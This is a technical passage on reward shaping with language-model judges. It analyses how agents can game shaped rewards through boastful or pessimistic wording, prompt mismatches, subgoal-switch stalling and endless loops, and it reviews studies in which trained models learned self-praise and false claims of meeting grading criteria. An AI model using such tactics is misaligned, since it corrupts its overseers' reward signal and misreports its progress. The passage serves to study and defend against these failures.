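An agent that works in language often writes part of what the scoring model reads, such as notes, progress summaries, messages to a user or its own reasoning, whereas an agent in a grid puzzle can change its score only by moving. Two language agents in the same situation can therefore get different scores because one described it more favourably. Policy invariance can still hold, provided the software uses the same text for the score it adds when the agent reaches a state and the score it subtracts when the agent leaves.

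### Text as part of the state

Let s be the state of the world and m the text that the scoring model sees. Now treat the pair (s, m) as the state. An action can change the world, the text or both, and the potential is the score of the pair, Φ(s, m). A move from (s, m) to (s′, m′) adds

γΦ(s′, m′) − Φ(s, m)

This is ordinary potential-based shaping on a larger set of states. The theorem does not require an accurate score, so Φ can depend on the wording as much as on the world. If the software uses the same text and score when the agent enters a state as when it leaves, and sets the final score to zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s_0, m_0) on every route.

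Suppose the agent picks up the key and can write either a plain note, which scores 0.5, or a boastful one, which scores 0.9. The boast adds 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 to the shaping term for that move. On the next move, the software subtracts 0.9 instead of 0.5. Discounted by one step, the extra 0.4 is also worth 0.396, so the agent gains nothing. If the boast stays in its notes and inflates every later score, the software subtracts each of those scores too, the last of them on the final move.

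None of this makes the agent honest, because both notes leave the return unchanged and a policy that boasts does as well as one that doesn't. Boasting lowers the return only if writing the boast takes a separate move, which delays reaching the goal. The argument also covers only the return of the whole episode, so a training method that compares each step's reward separately, as in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, can still reinforce the boast.

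Because of timing, the score added when the agent arrives at a state can differ from the score subtracted when it leaves, even when both prompts use the agent's own text. Suppose the software scores the transcript on arrival and again on departure, after the agent has written out its reasoning about the next move. The agent can then reduce the subtracted score by writing pessimistic reasoning. If the reasoning cuts the score from 0.5 to 0.4, the agent gains a net 0.1 on every visit, before discounting.

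One solution is to reuse the arrival score. Another is to treat the writing as a move with its own shaping term. If writing takes no time, that term is Φ(s, longer text) − Φ(s, m), or −0.1 here, which cancels the agent's gain from writing.

### A gap that pays at every step

A larger failure occurs if the software scores arrivals from the agent's account and departures from a neutral description of the same state. This could easily happen if two parts of a program build the two prompts. As with the earlier gap of 0.06 between two prompts, the agent then gains on every visit. If the account outscores the neutral description by δ on average, an agent that never finishes collects

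δ(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = γδ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.02, this is 0.99 × 0.02/0.01 = 1.98, about twice the task reward of 1. The table compares three plans in the locked room. It omits the start-state term, which is the same for all three.

| Gap δ | Straight to the goal | One detour, then the goal | Endless loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9801 | 0.9606 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.9900 |
| 0.02 | 1.0195 | 1.0386 | 1.9800 |
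| 0.05 | 1.0786 | 1.1556 | 4.9500 |

The best plan changes abruptly between the second and third rows. Postponing a reward of 1 by one step lowers its discounted value by 1 − γ, and the extra visit adds γδ, so postponing increases the return whenever δ exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. The same comparison applies at every later step, so above this threshold the best plan never finishes. With γ = 0.999 the threshold falls to about 0.001. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the gap needed to stop the agent from finishing.

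A time limit reduces the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. If the episode ends after 20 moves and δ is 0.02, the agent can drop the key and pick it up again eight times, then reach the goal on move 19. This earns 1.162, compared with 1.020 for going straight to the goal.

The gap can also be negative, if the neutral description scores higher than the agent's account. Each visit then reduces the agent's total reward. With δ = −0.02, a task with 41 or more intermediate states is no longer worth finishing if the agent can end the episode immediately for no reward.

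These calculations treat δ as fixed, but an agent that chooses its words can increase it. Suppose the agent can describe each state in ten ways, whose phrasing effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03. If it picked a wording at random, the average gap would be zero. But each wording has the same effect every time it is used, so the agent can learn which one scores highest. Even if all ten descriptions are true, the highest score is on average 1.54 × 0.03 = 0.046 too high, more than four times the threshold.

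### Changing the subgoal

The subgoal in a scoring prompt is also text, and the agent influences it by completing subgoals or failing at them. In the procedure by Hounwanou and colleagues, as explained earlier, a change of subgoal leaves a state's arrival and departure scores mismatched. If the change happens when the agent reaches state s after t moves, the leftover is

γ^t [Φ(s, old) − Φ(s, new)]

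With scores of 0.9 under the old subgoal and 0.1 under the new one, each switch leaves 0.8 uncancelled before discounting. In the locked room, the subgoal changes once when the agent has the key and once when the door is open. After discounting, the uncancelled amounts add up to 0.792 + 0.784 = 1.576, which is more than the 0.9801 that reaching the goal is worth.

Longer plans make this worse. Hounwanou and colleagues' planner, Qwen-2.5, broke 20 grid tasks into an average of 8.0 subgoals each, compared with about 3.6 in the hand-written reference plans. A plan with eight subgoals has seven switches, which could leave a total of 5.6 before discounting.

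The procedure can also request a new plan when the agent has spent too long on one subgoal, so the agent could cause a switch by stalling. The shaping rewards unhelpful replanning and penalises helpful replanning, because the agent gains 0.8 when the new plan replaces a nearly finished subgoal with a distant one and loses 0.8 when it replaces a hopeless subgoal with one that is almost complete.

The corrected term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), scores the new state under the subgoal that applies after the move, so the software must check for completion and do any replanning before it computes the term. The shaping total is then −Φ(s_0, g_0) on every route, regardless of what caused the subgoal to change.

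With the correction, completing a subgoal can lower the potential, which penalizes the agent for making progress. For example, if the start scores 0.8 for "pick up the key" and the next state scores 0.1 for "open the door", picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.701. This penalty does not change the best policy.

A potential that counts finished subgoals avoids this. It could add the current subgoal's score to the number of finished subgoals, then divide the total by the number of subgoals in the plan. With three subgoals, picking up the key would raise the potential from 0.267 to 0.367 and give a shaping reward of 0.096. If the planner later rewrites the plan, the terms still cancel as long as the software scores each state with the same plan when the agent arrives and when it leaves.

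### Wording that raises scores

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much text can change a score while the world stays the same. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, using a language model to rewrite only the agent's reasoning while keeping every action and screenshot fixed. False claims of progress increased by 20 to 30 percentage points the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judged successful. Changes of style alone increased it by 5 to 10 points. Because the researchers designed these rewrites, the experiment measures how vulnerable the judges are, not whether an agent would discover the weakness.

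*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar effect in text that nobody had rewritten. It compared Qwen3-8B and six versions of it trained on conversations, each with and without visible thinking. One judge scored all seven models higher when they thought, by up to 8.4%. A judge from a different model family preferred all seven when they didn't think. Hiding the thinking from the first judge removed most of its preference for six of the seven. All six trained versions completed fewer items on a checklist of factual requirements when they thought, although the drop was statistically significant for only three.

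Text from the agent doesn't always sway a judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess code changes with and without the coding agent's final message, across 2,100 combinations of agent and software issue. Including the message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and the confidence intervals rule out average increases above about 3.5 points. This is good evidence that an ordinary closing message does little when the judge can read the code. But nobody had trained these agents against the judges, and such training would reward them for finding persuasive wording.

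In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that search directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the first judge's score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

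The model found a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Since the researchers added the bonus themselves, the experiment shows that training can find a judge's preference for certain wording, but it doesn't measure how strong such preferences are in ordinary judges.

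Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a strong one that they had not planted. They trained a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to science questions, then trained it further on scores from a Qwen3-32B judge. The model learned to claim that its answers met the grading criteria. After 600 steps of the second stage, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

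That comparison closely resembles the two-prompt failure, because the same judge gave the same texts very different scores under two sets of instructions. If the first prompt scored arrivals and the second scored departures, the gap would be 0.426, about 42 times the threshold for endless loops. However, the outcome did not depend only on the judge. A model that started from a different kind of imitation training had only 1.7% of its answers flagged, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

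A better judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B against a weak judge and a strong one, and measured the share of newly won credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The errors went beyond wording, as the judge often gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement or for a point that the answer only implied.

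The rise is more informative than the level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that if a judge's scores are all too high by the same constant, this bias cannot make true quality fall while the score rises. A constant bias would also cancel in shaping. Bias that depends on the text causes the trouble, because training can then move the agent towards texts that the judge overrates.

In nearly all of these training experiments, the judge scored a finished answer and the model received that score as its reward. In shaping terms, the final potential was not set to zero. The results therefore show that a trained agent can find wording that raises its score when a higher score increases its total reward, but not that it would gain from a potential whose terms cancel.

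### Defences

The most dependable defence is to use the same text for the scores on arrival and departure, because this works however easily the text can sway the judge's score. The software saves the text it scored on arrival, preferably with the score, and reuses it on departure. If it saves only the text and calls the model twice, the terms cancel only on average. The prompt's instructions and answer format must also match, since Feldhus and colleagues showed that a change of format can change a verdict.

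The defence fails if the text changes unnoticed between the agent's arrival at a state and its departure. For example, software often shortens a long transcript to fit the model's input limit. If a boast raises the score on arrival but has been cut by the time the agent leaves, the agent keeps the extra reward. The defence also fails if the final score is never subtracted, because the agent then keeps whatever it gained from the last text.

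If a fixed program writes the description, the agent can change the text only by changing the world. In the locked room, the program can fill in a template from the simulator's variables, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open. If the template omits a useful fact, the potential gives poorer guidance, but the terms still cancel.

Leaving out the agent's account can discard useful evidence. *Gaming the Judge* reports that the share of real successes that judges recognised fell by up to 13 percentage points when the original, unmanipulated reasoning was hidden. A fuller machine record may make up for some of that loss. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a judge of phone tasks did much better with the complete history of screenshots and actions than with the final state alone. With the full history, its F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms and is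 1 at best, was 0.87 on English tasks. Marking where the agent had tapped raised it to 0.91.

A neutral description is harder to produce when the agent's task is to write something. If the agent is drafting a report, the report is part of the world state, and any useful description has to quote or summarise it. The agent can then put persuasive text in the report. Matching the two scores still protects against this, but the template does not.

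A separate model could also paraphrase the agent's account several times, and the scores could then be averaged. This should weaken tricks that depend on particular words, but a false claim that the door is open survives any faithful paraphrase. In *Gaming the Judge*, such claims did more damage than changes in style. Changing the judge or its instructions may not help either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models that earned nearly the maximum score from their training judges. One of them did so by writing text aimed at the judge instead of useful answers. Its approach also worked on a different judge in a separate benchmark, and several rewrites of the judging prompt failed to stop it.

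Warnings and stricter instructions have had similar results. In *Gaming the Judge*, telling GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase in false successes from 27 to 18 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of changes to a judge of code quality, tested against expert labels for 54 repositories. Only making the judge write its reasons before its score got it past its earlier ceiling; tighter definitions and rules for known defects didn't. Even then, its scores exactly matched the experts' only 51.85% of the time.

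A partial improvement may not be enough for shaping. If paraphrasing and warnings together cut a gap of 0.06 by three quarters, the remaining 0.015 is still above 0.0101, the threshold at which the agent prefers never to finish.

Hiding the scores from the agent prevents it from reacting to a lucky draw before its next move, which is how it gained from waiting in the earlier examples. But hiding them does not remove the effect of a repeatable gap in the scores. The training algorithm still receives rewards that contain the scores, so wording that raises the reward becomes more common.

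## When noisy scores make learning slower than no shaping

If a state's arrival and departure scores have the same average, noise in them doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes good actions harder to tell from bad ones. Shaping speeds up learning only if its guidance helps more than the noise slows it down.

### Advantages and value estimates

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. After each batch of experience, they raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and lower the probability of those that did worse. An action's advantage is the return it leads to, on average, minus the average return from the same state. GRPO estimates it by comparing a group of attempts. PPO trains a second network, the value estimate V(s), to predict the return from each state. After each move, it computes

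δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better the move turned out than V predicted. A single δ depends heavily on V, which is inaccurate early in training. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) therefore adds the δs of later moves, with shrinking weights:

advantage estimate = δ_0 + γλδ_1 + (γλ)²δ_2 + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the first δ counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves the return the agent received minus V(s_0). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes GAE as a weighted average of estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead, so λ trades bias against variance. A common choice is 0.95.

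### How much noise reaches the advantage

Suppose the value estimate has learned the mean potential. In the shaped task it then predicts V(s) − Φ̄(s), where V(s) is its prediction without shaping. Let y′ be the error in the new state's arrival score and x the error in the old state's departure score. The δ for a move is

R + γY − X + γ[V(s′) − Φ̄(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ̄(s)] = R + γV(s′) − V(s) + γy′ − x

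This is the δ without shaping plus the noise γy′ − x.

With a fresh score per call, all the errors are independent, so the noise in one δ has variance σ²(1 + γ²). GAE multiplies each later δ by another factor of γλ, and its variance by (γλ)². Over a long episode, the noise in the advantage has variance

σ²(1 + γ²) / (1 − (γλ)²)

With one score per visit, a state's arrival error is also its departure error on the next move. GAE adds the next state's error with weight γ and subtracts it with weight γλ, leaving γ(1 − λ). The same happens for every later state, with an extra factor of γλ each time. The error of the state the agent is leaving has nothing to cancel it, because the agent received that arrival score before the move being judged. The variance is

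σ²[1 + γ²(1 − λ)² / (1 − (γλ)²)]

With one score per state, the value estimate can learn each state's score, including its error, so no noise remains.

| λ | Fresh score per call | One score per visit | One score per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98σ² | 1.98σ² | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.61σ² | 1.05σ² | 0 |
| 0.95 | 17.15σ² | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 1 | 99.50σ² | 1.00σ² | 0 |

With σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.95, fresh scores add noise with a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.10 for one score per visit. At λ = 1, the standard deviation with fresh scores rises to 1.00, which equals the reward for reaching the goal.

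With one score per visit, nearly all the remaining noise comes from the state the agent is leaving, and this part works like a baseline, which is a number that doesn't depend on the action and is subtracted from the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that subtracting a baseline preserves the expected update. If the key state scores 0.6 on arrival when its mean is 0.5, the agent loses an extra 0.1 on its next move, whether it opens the door or drops the key. It makes only one of those moves on that visit, so the update wrongly discourages that move. Over many visits, these errors average out, so they add variance but no bias.

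If the value estimate takes the stored score Y as an input, the remedy described earlier for time limits, it can remove even this noise. It then predicts V(s) − Y, and every scoring error cancels for any λ. This doesn't work with fresh scores, because the model produces the departure score only after the agent has moved.

### When the guidance disappears

The mean potential has also dropped out of δ. Once the value estimate is accurate, shaping therefore no longer guides the agent, which learns from the same average advantages as it would without shaping. Shaping can speed up learning only while the value estimate is inaccurate, but fresh scores add noise throughout training.

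At λ = 1, shaping gives no direct guidance even at the start, because it changes the average return from state s by −Φ̄(s) whatever the agent does next. A good mean potential can still help as a baseline until the value estimate can serve as one. The same applies to methods that evaluate an attempt by its total return, including the usual form of GRPO. With fresh scores, these methods accumulate noise over the whole episode and gain very little from shaping.

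Guidance can also fail when the potential is exact. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and trained Q-learning agents with different starting action values. Agents whose values all started at −1 or 1 hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed that. With this potential, an optimal action earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and any other action earns less. An agent that starts at −1 therefore raises the value of its first choice, which may be poor, and keeps repeating it.

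They also point out that discounting can make the reward negative when a positive potential rises only slightly. With γ = 0.99, a step from a state with a potential of 0.5 must raise the potential by more than 0.005 to earn a positive reward. Scoring noise makes negative rewards much more common. A step from a mean potential of 0.50 to 0.55 earns 0.0445 on average, but with fresh scores and normal errors of σ = 0.1, it earns a negative reward 38% of the time.

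### A break-even rule

How many tries does the agent need before the guidance stands out from the noise? Suppose that the value estimate is still flat, λ is 0, and two actions lead to states whose mean potentials differ by d after discounting. If each try has noise variance v, the standard sample-size formula gives the number of times the agent must try each action:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² v/d² ≈ 15.7 v/d²

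The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A learning algorithm adjusts its policy a little after every batch rather than running significance tests, but n is still useful for comparing signals.

With fresh scores, v is 0.01 × 1.9801 = 0.0198, and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 124 tries per action. Averaging five scores each time cuts this to about 25, although the total number of model calls stays about the same. Since n depends on the square of σ/d, halving the gap quadruples the number of tries. In the locked room, opening the door and dropping the key lead to states whose potentials differ by 0.6, so a single try of each is usually enough. For a gap of 0.05, the noise measured for GPT-5.4 would require 11 to 18 tries per action, and the noise of the two older OpenAI judges would require about 56.

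Raising λ greatly increases the number of tries the agent needs with fresh scores. At λ = 0.95, it would need about 1,077 tries even if the whole gap of 0.05 reached the advantage, and later shaping terms usually cancel part of that gap. With one score per visit, it would need 64.

With one fixed score per state, there is no noise to average out, but the guidance can be wrong. If the scores of the two next states have independent errors with σ = 0.1 and their means differ by 0.05, the scores rank the states in the wrong order about 36% of the time. The potential then keeps steering the agent toward the wrong state, and the agent has to learn the right choice from the task reward.

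Without shaping, the agent has to compare how often each action leads to success. The same kind of calculation, ignoring discounting, gives these figures:

| Chance of success after each action | Tries per action, no shaping | Tries per action, λ = 1 with fresh scores over a long episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 158,500 |
| 60% and 40% | 94 | 485 |

An agent that rarely succeeds needs 124 tries with noisy shaping and 2,300 without it. Once the agent succeeds about half the time, it needs only 94 tries with the task reward alone, so learning from the same shaping is slower. Shaping therefore helps when its v/d² is lower than the task reward's, which can change during training. The last column shows the worst combination, in which the episode's total return includes all of the noise from shaping but none of its direct guidance.

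If the potential has no useful gap, shaping can only slow learning, as random potentials did for the agents in Devlin and Kudenko's maze.

The rule requires estimates of both the gap and the noise. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training language models for open-ended professional tasks, screens its judges with a similar check. It scores each of several answers to a prompt repeatedly, using the same judge configuration for every call, which separates stable differences between the answers from variation in the judge.

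A denser reward can help when it has no noise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, to stop revealing facts about chosen subjects. One reward was 1 if an answer contained no forbidden terms and 0 otherwise, and another fell gradually as the number of forbidden terms rose. With graded rewards, the model reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster. Software counted the terms exactly, so the model got extra information without extra noise.

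### Experiments with unreliable rewards

Most of the experimental evidence on reward noise comes from language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards with deliberately added errors. If a checker flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.8. Scoring noise that averages to zero leaves that difference unchanged and only adds variance, but it can add much more of it. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward can't exceed 0.25, while fresh scores over a long episode add nearly 1.

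Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors only slow learning or also change its outcome. They modelled GRPO as a competition between good and bad ways of answering. The outcome depends on J, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the checker passes wrong answers and fails right ones. The model predicts that training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker if J is positive, and makes the agent worse if J is negative. Experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems showed the predicted change at J = 0.

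The delay can still be very long. In the same model, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if the checker sometimes marks right answers wrong. Cutting that share to a tenth then takes ten times as long, rather than about three times.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of unreliable checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed or the model is penalized for moving away from the original. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, for example, runs with J = 0.3 finished with scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

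*Noise-corrected GRPO* found accuracy losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with correct rewards. It reached 69.4% when the checker passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones, and 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. The paper also proves that training with these errors settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs, which seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. The results differ because the paper's training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the errors weaken the reward's effect but not the penalty's. Some of the measured loss may also come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that in a short test, restoring PPO's usual clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

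How errors are shared between attempts also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems with three tests each. They flipped 10% of the test results in several ways, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. The table shows the best score on held-out problems, checked with error-free tests.

| What the software flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
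|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group of attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. At a 10% flip rate, the average advantage keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. When the software flips attempts separately, a bad attempt can rank above a good one in the same group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the result further. Fresh scores resemble separate flips because each attempt gets its own errors. The gaps in the table are plausible but uncertain, since most comparisons used only one or two runs.

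Tolerance of noise also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, possibly because the benchmark was in its training data. Good results with Qwen on mathematics are therefore weak evidence that noise is harmless.

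### Noise after group normalisation

Noise also weakens GRPO's updates, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which noise increases. Suppose half the attempts in a group succeed and get a reward of 1, while the rest fail and get 0. Without noise, the standard deviation is 0.5, so successes and failures are two standard deviations apart. Fresh scores with a total noise variance of 0.995 raise the standard deviation to about 1.12, which shrinks the gap to 0.90 standard deviations and cuts the useful part of the update by more than half. If training also penalizes moving away from the original model, the weaker update could also lower the final accuracy, even though the scores are right on average.

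When the attempts in a group are nearly equal, the division instead magnifies small differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) shows that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in one group produce nearly the same advantages after division as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 in another. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak, although this was a single diagnostic run.

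*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports larger differences for Llama-3.1-8B. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. The rewards came from a trained scoring network, so the noise was errors in its scores rather than variation between calls.

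*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, also found that dropping the division made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered. When the rewards were more spread out, either choice worked.

### An exact potential in a trading game

In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Wong and Campajola tested shaping with a potential that had no scoring error. They trained PPO to play a broker who handles clients' orders and trades in the market to limit the risk. This game already had a mathematical solution, so they could calculate the best action and exact value for every state, and they used that value as the potential. On average, the shaped reward for a move is then zero if the broker trades at the ideal speed and otherwise falls with the square of the error in speed, which looks like ideal guidance.

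Five agents trained with shaping and five without, in pairs with the same starting weights and market histories, for four million steps each. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in only three of the five pairs. Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. Without shaping, agents in this setting ended with average payoffs of roughly −6 to −7, while the best strategy earned 0.13, so a gain of 1.57 would still leave them far below the best strategy.

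The extra spread came from the market, where random changes in client orders and price signals change the value of the broker's position. The researchers had left a random price-movement term out of the reward because it averaged zero, but shaping added other random terms. An accurate value estimate could have removed these, since the new state's potential can be predicted from the state itself. It can't remove the error in a fresh language-model score, because that error isn't part of the state.

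Some evidence suggests that the value estimates weren't good enough. Wong and Campajola used the value estimates of agents trained without shaping to compare two nearby actions in each of 120 situations. The estimates picked the better action 51.7% of the time, about as often as chance. Yet in the same setting, they explained about 93% of the variation in returns. A value estimate can therefore predict returns well and still be little help in choosing an action.

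The study also used λ = 0.99 with no discounting. At that setting, GAE cancels 99% of the next state's potential on the following move, so the advantage contains little direct guidance. With fresh scores, this setting would add noise with a standard deviation of about 10σ. The weak result fits this analysis, but five pairs of runs are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or loss.

### The missing comparison

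A short search found no experiment that trained the same agent with both resampled and stored language-model potentials. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) has a related design that adds either new random noise each time the agent receives a reward or a bump that is the same every time. But the noise is artificial, and a single smooth bump is very different from a separate stored error for each state. In Müller and Kudenko's vision-language model system, the agent learns from a network fitted to the model's answers and never receives the raw answers as potentials. The predicted difference at λ = 0.95, between 17.15σ² for fresh scores and 1.02σ² for one score per visit, is therefore based only on the algebra.

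## Reusing a stored score: caches and deterministic decoding

If the software stores a state's score when the agent arrives and reuses it when the agent leaves, the shaping terms cancel exactly. It can keep the score in a permanent table or in a single variable that lasts until the next move. It could also try to make the model return the same score on every call, but that takes more than setting the temperature to zero.

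### A table or a single number

A permanent table gives one score per state. Programmers call such a table a cache, and this use of it memoization. Whenever the software needs a state's potential, it follows the same steps:

1. Return 0 if the episode has ended in this state.
2. Otherwise, build a key from the state, such as its caption.
3. Look up the key in the table and return the stored number if there is one.
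4. If there is none, call the model, store its answer under the key and return it.

The other method needs no table. The software scores the start state and stores the score in a variable. After each move, it scores the new state, multiplies that score by γ, and subtracts the stored score. It then replaces the stored score with the new state's score. This gives one score per visit, which Devlin and Kudenko's theorem covers.

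Carrying the score forward also nearly halves the number of calls in long episodes. When the final score is set to zero, an episode of T moves takes T calls instead of the 2T − 1 needed with fresh scores, so the locked room needs three calls instead of five. The 60,000 calls that Hounwanou and colleagues estimated for one training run would fall to about 30,000. A table can save far more calls when states recur. If a puzzle has 500 distinct states, the table needs at most 500 calls, however long training lasts. But if the state includes a growing transcript, the agent rarely meets the same state twice, and the table saves few calls.

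Carrying the score forward leaves some noise in the start state's score. If the software rescores the start state for each attempt in a GRPO group, the attempts get different returns even when they all fail. Scoring the start state once per group prevents this.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) also reuses a stored score. It trains models to predict how a text environment will change, and compares each group of five predictions with the same real state. Scoring the real state once per group instead of five times reduced the calls per batch from 320 to 192.

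### Choosing the key

The simplest cache key is the exact text of the prompt, but it can give one state several entries, because a caption might list the same objects in varying order or include a timer. If the software rebuilds such a caption when the agent leaves the state, even a single visit can produce two keys and two scores.

A safer cache key lists the simulator's variables in a fixed order, such as the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Leaving out a useful variable makes the guidance worse because some states will share a score. Without the door variable, "key in hand" and "door open" might both score 0.5, and opening the door would earn 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 instead of 0.292.

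When states rarely repeat exactly, the software can look for a similar cache entry instead of an exact match. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025) does this for suggested actions rather than potentials. A trained model turns each raw state into a description, which the software uses to find a stored answer from a language model. The system keeps adjusting the cache during training.

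Changing the cache during an episode would be risky when its scores are used as potentials. Suppose the agent opens the door and the most similar cache entry has a score of 0.6. Before the agent moves on, another copy training in parallel adds a closer match with a score of 0.8. The software then subtracts 0.8 for a state that added only 0.6, so the agent loses 0.2 before discounting.

Parallel copies can also cause trouble, even with exact keys. Two copies may look up a new state at the same moment, find nothing and call the model separately. If the first gets a score of 0.55 and the second overwrites it with 0.45, the first copy gains 0.1 when it leaves the state. Deleting old entries has a similar effect if it happens between arrival and departure.

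The key should also contain the current goal, the scoring prompt and the model version, because changing any of them can change the mean potential. But adding the goal doesn't fix the subgoal mismatch in Hounwanou and colleagues' procedure, because the arrival and departure lookups would use different keys.

Using both storage methods solves all of these problems. The software updates the subgoal first, looks up the arrival score once, and carries that number forward until the agent leaves. Later changes to the table affect only later visits.

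### Errors that stay in the table

Storing scores in a table turns scoring noise into a fixed error for each state. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can make exploration harder. In a corridor of 20 states whose mean potentials rise by 0.05 per step, the chance of ranking two neighboring states wrongly is 36%, as calculated earlier, so about 7 of the 19 steps forward would lead to a lower stored score. If each visit produced a new score, the upward trend would eventually emerge, but with a table the same steps remain misleading on every visit.

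Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of wrong guidance on a simulated robot arm that had to open a door. They replaced their vision-language model with a program that reported which of two images showed more progress, but gave the wrong answer a chosen share of the time. They then fitted the potential to these answers. Over 20 runs per setting, agents generally learned faster when more of the answers were right. When fewer than half were right, agents tended to start off worse than agents without shaping.

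The agents still learned the task when every answer was wrong, and they did better overall than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even bad guidance may have made exploration more efficient. The result fits the theory, but it comes from only one task, and a fitted network's errors are probably smoother than the separate errors in a table.

The software can replace a bad entry between episodes without breaking the cancellation in new episodes. But if the agent also learns from stored moves, those moves still contain the old score.

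### Replay buffers

Many agents keep their past moves in a replay buffer and train on each move repeatedly. Each stored reward includes a shaping term computed when the agent made the move. If the potential has changed since then, the software can keep the old term or recompute it.

Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing only the arrival score. Suppose the potentials in the locked room were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when the agent moved, and have since risen to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The final score is still zero.

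| Move | Original term | Only arrival score recomputed | Both scores recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → key in hand | 0.295 | 0.394 | 0.294 |
| Key in hand → door open | 0.292 | 0.391 | 0.291 |
| Door open → goal | −0.800 | −0.800 | −0.900 |
| Discounted total | −0.2000 | −0.0030 | −0.3000 |

Recomputing only the arrival scores adds 0.1 per visit before discounting, about ten times the gap at which an agent does better by never finishing.

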